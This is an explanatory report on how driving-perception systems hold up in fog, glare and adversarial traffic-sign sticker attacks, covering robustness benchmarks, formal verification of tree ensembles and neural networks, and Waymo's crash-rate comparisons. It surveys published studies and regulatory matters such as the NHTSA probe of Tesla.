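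Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports private messages in which Musk takes a less absolute position on radar. He wrote that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed and ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available, and if that is true, Musk's reasoning favours putting radar back in Tesla's cars.

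TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports Tesla's claim that the camera-only Model 3 and Model Y kept or improved their US and European safety ratings, and did better than the radar versions at automatic braking for pedestrians. This is good evidence that ordinary driving does not require radar, but little evidence of how the cars perform in fog, because rating tests normally take place in good visibility.

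Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of evidence for regulatory exemptions, covers nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in 2025. Over those miles, automatic emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often than in Teslas that people drove themselves. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and they take over when it gets into difficulty. Activation counts may also miss failures in fog, because emergency braking in these cars depends on cameras too and may not activate if they don't detect a stopped truck.

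### The case for radar and lidar

Radar and lidar fail under different conditions from cameras. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. Lidar uses near-infrared light, which fog scatters much as it scatters visible light. But lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar.

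The answer to Musk's question about which sensor wins affects both missed vehicles and false alarms. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 5% of vehicles in fog, independently. A car that brakes when either detects a vehicle misses only 0.25% of them, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If the car brakes only when both agree, it has far fewer false alarms but misses almost 10% of vehicles. A network that combines the raw signals can do better than either rule by relying less on the camera when the image is poor. Real misses are unlikely to be fully independent, since small or distant objects are hard for both sensors to detect.

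Disagreement between sensors can also alert a car that its cameras may be failing, as when radar tracks a vehicle that the cameras miss. FSD has to detect camera failure from the degraded images. Tesla's cameras overlap, and the company relied on this in a recall to enable blindness detection for the cameras in the pillars between the doors. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, the other cameras kept lane changes safe when one of these was blocked. Overlap helps when mud covers one lens but helps little in a fog bank, which affects every camera at once.

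There is little direct evidence from Tesla's own cars. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which former employees, test drivers and safety officials described more crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar, but the summary gives no rates. Tesla's internal document "Radar Saves Us" might contain some. Electrek guesses from the title that it will show that radar catches what cameras miss. NHTSA, which has read it, describes it more cautiously as relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

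Waymo, whose cars use cameras, lidar and radar, disagrees with Tesla. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, reports that the company still considers lidar and radar part of the safest way to run a robotaxi service at scale, at least for now. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question.

### How corruption tests work

Researchers measure how poor visibility affects a model by adding artificial fog, blur or snow to ordinary recordings and running it on both versions. Most of these tests are based on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C contains copies of a standard collection of photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity.

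For each kind of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average over the 15 kinds, multiplied by 100, is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores about 77. But ResNet-50 was also more accurate on clean photographs, with an error of 24% against AlexNet's 44%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only the increase in error due to corruption, ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet.

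Driving benchmarks often use a simpler measure, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) applies it to camera-only detectors on nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. The corruptions include fog, snow, motion blur, lost frames and failed cameras, at three levels of severity. The ratio favors models with low clean scores, much as the shift gap does for patient records. DETR3D had the better ratio, keeping 71% of its clean score of 0.42 while BEVFormer kept 60% of its 0.52, but BEVFormer's average score under corruption was still slightly higher, at 0.31 against 0.30.

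### Camera, lidar and combined detectors

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced corrupted versions of nuScenes and of KITTI, an older German dataset. The table gives nuScenes results for BEVFormer, for the lidar detector CenterPoint and for BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises missed objects and false detections.

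| Simulated condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 66.1 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 64.4 |

The combined detector was the most accurate in every row. Snow nearly disabled the camera detector, while the lidar and combined detectors kept more than 90% of their accuracy. In fog, the camera and combined detectors each kept 79% of their clean accuracy and the lidar detector only 74%, so lidar does not solve the problem of fog. The more recent combined detector in *RoboFusion* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did much better in the same simulated fog, with its score falling only from 69.9 to 67.0.

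On KITTI, adding camera images made detection in fog worse. The lidar detector PV-RCNN scored 84.4 on clean data and 79.5 in simulated fog. Focals Conv, which also uses camera images, started slightly higher at 85.9 but fell to 44.6. Musk warns about this kind of conflict, in which a bad signal from one sensor spoils a good one from another. But here the bad signal came from the camera, and the results on nuScenes suggest that a better design can avoid much of the loss.

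A detector that combines sensors can also depend too heavily on one of them. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MetaBEV* by removing all lidar data. Their network, designed to work with either camera or lidar alone, scored 35.5 points higher than BEVFusion on a 100-point scale. A second sensor provides redundancy only if developers have trained and tested the system without the first. Simulated sensor faults in tables of vehicle data support this conclusion.

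None of these comparisons includes radar, the sensor that Tesla removed and that should in principle work best in fog. They also test research models, so they don't measure FSD's accuracy.

### Does artificial fog predict real fog?

Better simulations make the fog thicker with distance. At a distance d, the share of an object's contrast that survives is

t = e^(−βd)

where β measures the density of the fog. Visibility is roughly 3/β, so β is 0.03 per metre when visibility is 100 metres. A car 50 metres away then keeps e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. The software multiplies each pixel by t and fills in the rest with the colour of the fog. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so only e^(−3), or 5%, of its usual return from the same car comes back. This helps to explain CenterPoint's result.

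ImageNet-C has no distance data, so its fog can cover a near object as thickly as a far one. Even simulations that use distance usually leave out droplets on the windscreen and headlights reflecting off the fog at night. Glare is even harder to simulate, because direct sun can saturate a camera's sensor and destroy detail that an artificial flare only covers. Simulated sunlight had no effect on the camera detector in the table, but that is no reassurance about driving into a low sun, since glare is one of the conditions in NHTSA's investigation.

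Tesla said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare. Working from raw sensor readings could recover detail that normal image processing discards, though not detail that a saturated sensor never recorded. The regulator has asked for Tesla's tests of the method.

Studies disagree on whether robustness to artificial conditions carries over to real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 image classifiers and often found little or no transfer from artificial corruptions to natural changes in the data. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that training on artificially altered images helped with some real changes, including blur. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and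 Van Gool, 2018) showed that training on simulated fog improved a network's results on real foggy streets.

Artificial fog is therefore useful for training detectors and for finding those that fail badly, but it is a poor basis for predicting how accurate a given car will be on a foggy road. For that, developers need recordings such as those in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020), which come from about 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe and from a fog chamber. A chamber lets researchers repeat a scene with and without fog, which is almost impossible on a public road, but it can hold only a few simple scenes.

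These benchmarks also don't test whether a system detects when its cameras see poorly, which is the subject of the Tesla investigation. They measure only how well a detector sees. A more relevant test would thicken the fog step by step and record the fog density at which the detection distance falls below the stopping distance, and the density at which the alert goes off. The system would pass if the alert came first. NHTSA's questions about detection distances and alert times cover much of the information such a test would need.

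### Driving networks without object labels

Corruption benchmarks for detectors assume that the software produces a list of objects, each with a label and a position. An end-to-end driving network, trained largely on examples of human driving, turns camera images directly into a planned path or into steering and braking, and may never produce a label such as "pedestrian". Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Tesla's network as identifying objects and planning a path, but a network can represent an object internally without outputting a label that an outsider can check.

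NHTSA seems to have anticipated this. It asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, but allowed Tesla to send comparable test data if no such figure exists. It also asked for the path FSD had planned in each crash and the picture of the surroundings on the driver's screen. The planned path is better evidence because the screen may show a vehicle that had little influence on the plan, or omit one that influenced it.

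Some end-to-end networks produce intermediate labels. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) describes UniAD, which detects and tracks objects before it plans a path, so researchers can test each stage. If a network has no such stages, they can train a small classifier to read labels from its internal signals. Success would show that the signals contain this information, but not that the network uses it to control braking.

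The alternative is to test the driving itself by running the same recording with and without fog and comparing the planned paths. This can be badly misleading. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that networks on nuScenes often planned mainly from the car's own speed and motion, because most of the drives are simple. Fog will barely change the plan of a network that hardly uses its cameras, so the network will look robust until it has to react to a stopped car ahead.

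A simulator avoids this problem, because the car's decisions change what happens next and a missed vehicle leads to a crash. Engineers can place a stopped truck in fog of a known density and check whether the car slows down or warns the driver in time, without labeling the truck. But a crash does not show whether the network failed to detect the truck, got its distance wrong, or detected it but planned badly. To find out, engineers can repeat the run with one thing changed, such as the fog's density or the truck's position.

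## Worst-case input changes: altered traffic signs and proofs for boosted trees

Rerunning a recorded drive in thicker fog tests a few of the ways an image can change. A worst-case test checks whether any change of at most ε alters the classifier's answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that the classifier gets it wrong.

The size of a change usually means the largest change to any single number in the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 3, every pixel may move up or down by as much as 3, all at the same time, which few people would notice. For each input x there is a smallest change r* that alters the answer:

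r* = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Here f is the classifier, δ is the list of changes and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest one. The classifier is robust at x for every ε below r*.

Tiny changes can matter because they add up. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values. Random changes of +1 or −1 to each pixel mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 100, but an attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move it by 10,000. A classifier can therefore classify images correctly despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone deliberately changes each pixel by the same amount.

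A successful attack shows that r* is no larger than the change it used, but a failed attack does not show that r* is larger than the change it tried, because a better attack might succeed. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared an attack with exact calculations of r* for boosted trees that recognise spam web pages. With inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the changes found by the attack averaged 0.027, while the true smallest change averaged 0.00076, about 35 times less.

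### Stickers on traffic signs

In the best-known physical adversarial examples, a few stickers caused a network to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. Eykholt and colleagues report in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) that the stickers worked in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

That network only had to classify a sign, but a car needs a detector, which must also find the sign in the whole scene. A reply published within months found that physically altered stop signs did not fool the standard detectors of the time (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a similar earlier dispute, in which researchers doubted that attacks would survive realistic changes of viewpoint and others soon produced some that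 did. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs in real driving conditions.

A weakness in one system is little evidence about cars in general. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling brands, using three published methods for hiding a sign from a car. The cars' software is secret, so they designed the stickers using two public models and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car. They tested each combination three times.

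The stickers failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for models the attacker had not seen. The published rates also poorly predicted which method would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while one with a rate of 18.9% worked in one of the two successful combinations.

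One likely reason is that researchers design a sticker to exploit the errors of one model, and a different network may not share those errors. Even networks that differ only in their random seed can fail on different images.

Wang and colleagues suggest sign memory as another reason. Three of the four cars needed to detect a sign for only one second to keep it in memory for at least a minute, until they had passed the sign's location. (Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, discarded an object's history whenever its label changed.) To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers independently succeed 90% of the time at each, the car misses the sign in only 35% of cases.

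But the test results fit this explanation poorly. The only car without the memory resisted every sticker, and the only car the stickers fooled had the memory. Differences between the public models and the cars' software probably explain most of the failed attacks. The memory also has a drawback, because a car that detects a fake sign once will remember it. A fake with a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of ten moments would have a 65% chance of registering.

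The risk varied widely between cars, which the average success rate doesn't show. Most of these cars were safe from the stickers, but two designs worked in every trial on one model, and other cars with the same software probably share the fault. The tests took place in bright sunshine at 5 mph, so they don't show how the stickers would work at normal speeds or in poor light.

### Checking a few trees by hand

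Road tests can find failures but can't prove that there are none. For boosted trees, software can often determine for certain whether any exist, because a tree's output changes only when an input crosses one of its thresholds.

For example, a model might have two trees and two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Tree 1 gives +0.6 if x₁ is below 0.5 and −0.4 otherwise. Tree 2 gives +0.3 if x₂ is below 0.7 and −0.5 otherwise. The model adds the two outputs and predicts one category if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

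| | x₂ below 0.7 | x₂ at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 0.5 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| x₁ at least 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The input (0.45, 0.60) scores +0.9. Raising x₁ by 0.05 moves it to the bottom row, where the score is −0.1 and the answer flips. Moving x₂ alone never flips the answer, because the score stays at +0.1 or above. The four cells cover every possible input, so this proves that the smallest change that flips the answer, r*, is 0.05.

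A single tree is easy to check. Each leaf corresponds to a box, defined by a range of values for each feature. Software measures the distance from the input to every box with a different answer, and the shortest distance is r*. Chen and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree.

### Why many trees are hard to check

With several trees, there may be no single allowed input that gives every tree its worst outcome. Suppose the model also has a third tree, which gives −0.3 if x₁ is below 0.42 and +0.2 otherwise. The input (0.45, 0.60) now scores +1.1. With ε = 0.05, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.40 to 0.50, and x₂ cannot reach its threshold.

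The model is robust here, because the lowest total that any single input within reach can produce is +0.1. Checking the trees one by one would raise a false alarm. The lowest output within reach is −0.4 for tree 1, +0.3 for tree 2 and −0.3 for tree 3, and these add up to −0.4, which would flip the answer. No input can produce all three, because tree 1 gives its lowest output only if x₁ rises, and tree 3 only if x₁ falls.

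An exact check therefore has to consider combinations of leaves. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* that ten trees with 64 leaves each have about 10¹⁸ such combinations. Many of these are impossible, but the software has to identify which ones.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Their proof converts 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into trees. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of yes-or-no values makes every clause in a list true, where each clause is three conditions joined by "or".

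Each clause becomes one tree. In a puzzle with 50 clauses, each tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and −50 if it is false, so a single false clause makes the total negative. Finding an input with a positive total is therefore the same as solving the puzzle, and a method that could quickly check any set of trees would quickly solve every such puzzle. Trees trained on real data are often much easier to check, so exact methods are useful in practice.

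### Exact solvers and faster bounds

Kantchelian and colleagues also proposed an exact method that uses mixed-integer programming to find the smallest input change that flips the classifier's prediction. It represents the trees with yes-or-no variables and adds constraints that exclude impossible combinations of leaves.

Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, translate the trees into a logical formula instead. Tree 1 in the example would become "either x₁ is below 0.5 and the output is 0.6, or x₁ is at least 0.5 and the output is −0.4." The rest of the formula adds up the trees' outputs and requires an input within ε that gets a different answer. A general-purpose logic solver then either finds such an input or proves that none exists. To save time, their tool, VeriGB, first deletes the leaves that no input within ε can reach.

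The VeriGB tests used boosted trees that classify German traffic signs with 90% to 97% accuracy, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3 or 5 on the scale from 0 to 255. The tool proved the models robust on 78% to 88% of the images and found counterexamples for 10% to 22%. About 1% remained undecided after ten minutes. In one counterexample, changes of at most 3 per pixel made a model classify an 80 km/h sign as a 30 km/h sign. The models had been trained on these images, so the results for new signs would probably be worse.

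VeriGB did worse on handwritten digits. With 100 trees of depth 10, it ran out of time on 60% of the images and proved only 15% robust, even for changes of 1. A model's confidence was also a poor guide to robustness. One model classified an image as a 1 with 95% confidence, then as a 7 with 90% confidence after a barely visible change.

Einziger and colleagues conclude that shallow trees tend to be more robust. Among digit models with about 96% accuracy, VeriGB proved 53% of the images robust for 100 trees of depth 4, but only 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20. The shallow model also had far more trees, which may explain the difference. When each model had 50 trees, VeriGB proved 24% of the images robust at depth 3 and 53% at depth 10, but the shallower model was less accurate, which may also have affected the result. Their house-price models support the conclusion better, because shallow trees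 were more robust for the same number of trees.

Chen and colleagues represent the leaves within reach as points in a graph, with a line joining two leaves from different trees if a single input can reach both. In the three-tree example, no line joins the leaf of tree 1 for high x₁ to the leaf of tree 3 for low x₁. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group has a region in common, so every clique with one leaf from each tree is a combination that a real input can produce. The example has three such cliques, with totals of +1.1, +0.6 and +0.1. None is negative, so no allowed change to the input can alter the answer.

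Listing all the cliques takes too long for hundreds of trees. The method therefore divides the trees into small groups, finds the possible combinations within each group, and adds up each group's worst result. In the example, grouping trees 1 and 3 gives a worst result of −0.2, and tree 2 adds +0.3, which yields the correct minimum of +0.1. In general, the method gives a lower bound on r*, so its estimate may be too low but never too high.

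The table covers four of the study's nine datasets, with all inputs scaled to the range 0 to 1. The times are averages per example for models with ordinary training.

| Data | Trees | Average r* | Exact solver | Clique method | Average bound from cliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 0.208 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 0.042 |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 0.011 | 6 min | 5 s | 0.011 |
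| Particle physics | 300 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 0.0022 |

The exact solver took a fraction of a second on the two medical models, so a hospital would not need an approximation. On the physics model, the clique method was about 3,000 times faster than the exact solver, and it proved a lower bound that was 79% of the true value.

### Training trees that are more robust or easier to check

Ordinary training chooses each threshold by how well it separates the training examples, even if many of them lie close to it. The robust training that Chen and colleagues tested assumes that any example within ε of a threshold could fall on either side, and scores the threshold by the worst split that could result. This favours thresholds in wide gaps between the classes.

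The average r* rose from 0.049 to 0.112 for diabetes, from 0.210 to 0.400 for breast cancer and from 0.011 to 0.264 for the digits. Accuracy on the digits stayed at 98.0%. On the two medical datasets it rose by more than a percentage point, but the test sets were so small that this is a difference of two patients in each. On the physics data, however, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%, and r* reached only 0.0084.

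Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, instead restrict the trees so that checking them is fast. If two trees split on the same input, their thresholds must be more than 2ε apart, so changing that input by at most ε cannot cross thresholds in both trees. In the three-tree example, the thresholds for x₁ are 0.50 and 0.42, so the condition holds for an ε of 0.03 but not for 0.05.

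Under this condition, a single altered input can always produce every tree's worst outcome at once, so adding up those outcomes gives the exact answer. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from trees that vote to boosted trees, where the checking time grows only in proportion to the trees' total size. This speed depends on measuring an input change by the largest change to any single feature. If the limit instead applies to the sum of the changes across all features, the problem is NP-hard even for the restricted trees, although the paper's program was still fast in tests.

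On images of T-shirts and dresses, restricted and ordinary boosted trees were both 97% accurate. At ε = 0.015, the program proved that the restricted model was correct and robust on 88% of the images. For the ordinary model, the standard tool ran out of time on many images, so it could only show that the share was between 47% and 89%. Checking 500 images took 4 seconds for a restricted model and 3,448 seconds for an ordinary one of the same size. On handwritten digits, however, the standard tool was at least as fast.

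The restriction may be more limiting in medicine. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than ten trees can split on the same column. A table with eight columns, like the diabetes data, could then support at most 80 trees, and only if each tree used a single column. An image with hundreds of pixels allows many more trees. The published tests used images of clothing and digits, and web spam data, so the loss of accuracy on a small clinical table is unknown.

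### Proofs for neural networks

Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks too, and it runs into the same problem of incompatible worst cases. Suppose a network's score is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and x can be anything from −1 to 1. Each ReLU unit can output up to 1, so a simple calculation puts the lowest score at 1.5 − 1 − 1, or −0.5. But one unit is active only when x is positive and the other only when it is negative, so the true minimum is 0.5.

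Bound propagation avoids some of these false alarms by carrying straight-line limits through the network, layer by layer. In this range, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two limits add up to 1 for every x, which proves that the score is at least 0.5. When the limits are too loose to prove the answer, the software calculates separate limits for positive and negative inputs to a unit. This is called branch and bound, and each split can double the number of cases.

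Developers of such tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools from 11 teams. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on eight teams. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in 2026. Vibecheck came second and PyRAT third.

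A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scored 100. A tool could therefore score high by doing better than its rivals, even if it left most of the problems unsolved.

The problems are also much smaller than those in a real car. One set uses three traffic sign networks in which most or all of the weights are +1 or −1. Their accuracy on German signs ranges from 82% to 96%. The set contains only nine images, each tested at five values of ε from 1 to 15, with a limit of eight minutes per problem. Another set is based on the object detector YOLO, but uses a much smaller network and images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a car's camera typically records more than a million pixels.

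A completed proof can still be wrong if the verification tool has a bug, so the competition includes problems with known answers. Rounding is another difficulty because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues had to standardize the software version and hardware used to check counterexamples, since small numerical differences can change the category of a case very close to the boundary.

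A developer today is more likely to be able to prove robustness for a small boosted-tree model of patient records than for a full-size camera network. Judging by the physics trees, the size of the problem seems to matter more than the type of model. None of these studies tests both types on the same task under the same conditions, so they don't show which is more robust in the worst case.

### Random changes instead of the worst one

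A worst-case test gives the same verdict whether one change in a billion alters the answer or half of them do. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes that leave the answer intact. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for an input x as

PR(x, ε) = probability that f(x + δ) = f(x)

where δ is a random change of size at most ε. In the example with two trees, suppose each input moves by a random amount of up to 0.06, with all amounts equally likely. The value of x₁ then lies between 0.39 and 0.51, and the answer flips only in the last 0.01 of that range. The probabilistic robustness is about 92%. For changes of up to 0.10, it falls to 75%. The worst-case verdict is "not robust" for both.

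Estimating this share only requires running the model on many altered inputs, so the method works for trees and networks of any size. If the model gives the same answer for 1,000 random changes to an image, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound may be too loose for a car, because at ten classifications a second, an error rate of 0.3% would produce a wrong label about every 33 seconds.

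Random changes can also expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization*, Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues (2023) trained XGBoost models of increasing complexity to predict house prices. The extra complexity seemed harmless on clean test data, but when they added a little random noise to every column, the error of the most complex models rose again. They recommend recalculating the leaf values with a penalty on large ones, which made the predictions less sensitive to noise.

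Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (July 2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured the probabilistic robustness of two CNNs that sort images of bowel tissue into nine types. The smaller network, ResNet-18, was 90.7% accurate on clean images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77% under random changes in colour saturation, 66% when the images were out of focus and 40% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but about as robust under motion blur, at 41%.

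Zhang and colleagues count an altered image as a success only if the network classifies it correctly, so images that the network got wrong even before the change lower the score. These may account for about nine points of the shortfall. The figures also depend on the choice of random changes, and stronger blur would have lowered them further. A figure of 40% is useful for comparing networks or types of damage, but it doesn't predict how often a laboratory's scanner would cause an error. That would require data on how often and how badly its images are blurred.

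### Where no attacker is likely

Zhao argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary where nobody is trying to cause errors, and that keeping the risk below an acceptable level is enough. The argument is persuasive for camera images and scans, because random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, so the worst combination is extremely unlikely to occur by accident. A proof that a classifier withstands tiny pixel changes also doesn't cover dense fog or a new scanner, which change an image far more and are much more common than attacks.

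Traffic signs are a partial exception, because anyone can reach them. A vandal can also cover a sign or take it down, which needs no knowledge of neural networks and affects human drivers too. An adversarial sticker is particularly dangerous because people may see nothing wrong and leave it in place. In a hospital, someone able to alter a patient's record could often do more harm by changing the diagnosis or prescription directly. Worst-case protection is easier to justify where someone profits from a particular answer, for example if an insurer pays according to a classifier's reading of a scan.

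The argument is weaker for small tables of patient data, even without an attacker. With eight columns, errors cancel out much less, and an ordinary measurement error can come close to the worst case. The average r* for the diabetes model was 0.049. If a blood glucose column runs from 0 to 200 mg/dL, that corresponds to about 10 mg/dL, a difference that could easily arise between two blood tests. Flipping the answer may also require small changes in the other columns, but those values can vary between visits too.

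No useful classifier can be robust for every patient, because some patients will always be close to the boundary between two answers. A robust classifier can also be wrong, since a sepsis alarm that never goes off would pass any test of whether small changes to its input alter its output.

The same software can also check properties unrelated to attacks. Devos and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether an XGBoost model's output always rises when a given input rises. A hospital could use this to test whether a higher lactate level ever lowers a patient's estimated risk of sepsis. If it does, the solver produces a pair of invented patients who differ only in lactate, and a doctor can judge whether the difference in estimated risk makes sense. A hospital could also calculate r* for each real patient and flag any result that a routine measurement error would overturn.

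## A driverless fleet: how much evidence shows that it is safe

A driverless car runs many classifiers at once, and most of their errors do no harm, because another sensor corrects them or the object is not in the car's way. A proof about one classifier, or its accuracy on a test set, is therefore a poor guide to how often the car will crash. The direct way to measure the crash rate is to count crashes over a very long distance.

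### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with a human benchmark, the number that average drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage data, and it covers passenger vehicles on surface streets but not freeways.

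Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark for human drivers, about 182 instead of 1,023. It also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The published figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 for the benchmark.

The table gives the injury crashes by type. The intervals come from the standard method for counts of independent events. They treat the benchmark as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

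| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
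| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37% to 73% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures count every crash regardless of fault, so this group includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind. Better classifiers can only partly prevent those. For head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, the difference (9 against 13) was not statistically significant.

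The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo cites for this method, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results, including 85% fewer serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. An earlier paper, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The overall reduction has barely changed as the mileage has grown.

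### Objections to the comparison

Waymo designed the comparison and benefits from a good result. But its crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and it publishes its mileage and list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used reports from all companies with driverless cars to compare their mix of crash types with that of human drivers. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in Waymo's comparison at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but it cannot measure crash rates because it has no mileage data.

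Insurance claims are another check, because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study 25.3 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

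A second objection concerns Waymo's correction for unreported human crashes. Waymo raises the injury benchmark because NHTSA estimates that police reports miss 32% of injury crashes, but that estimate is national and may not fit these five areas. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, and for front-to-rear crashes it would be only 23%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, so the 82% reduction there is more convincing.

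The fair benchmark also depends on where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does three-fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.4. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment, which is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the estimates for a few dense districts. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and more than half of the injury crashes in the benchmark. In the other four areas together, the reduction in injury crashes is about 73%.

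Waymo can also suspend service in dangerous weather, while the benchmark includes the crashes people have on those days. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures don't measure how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

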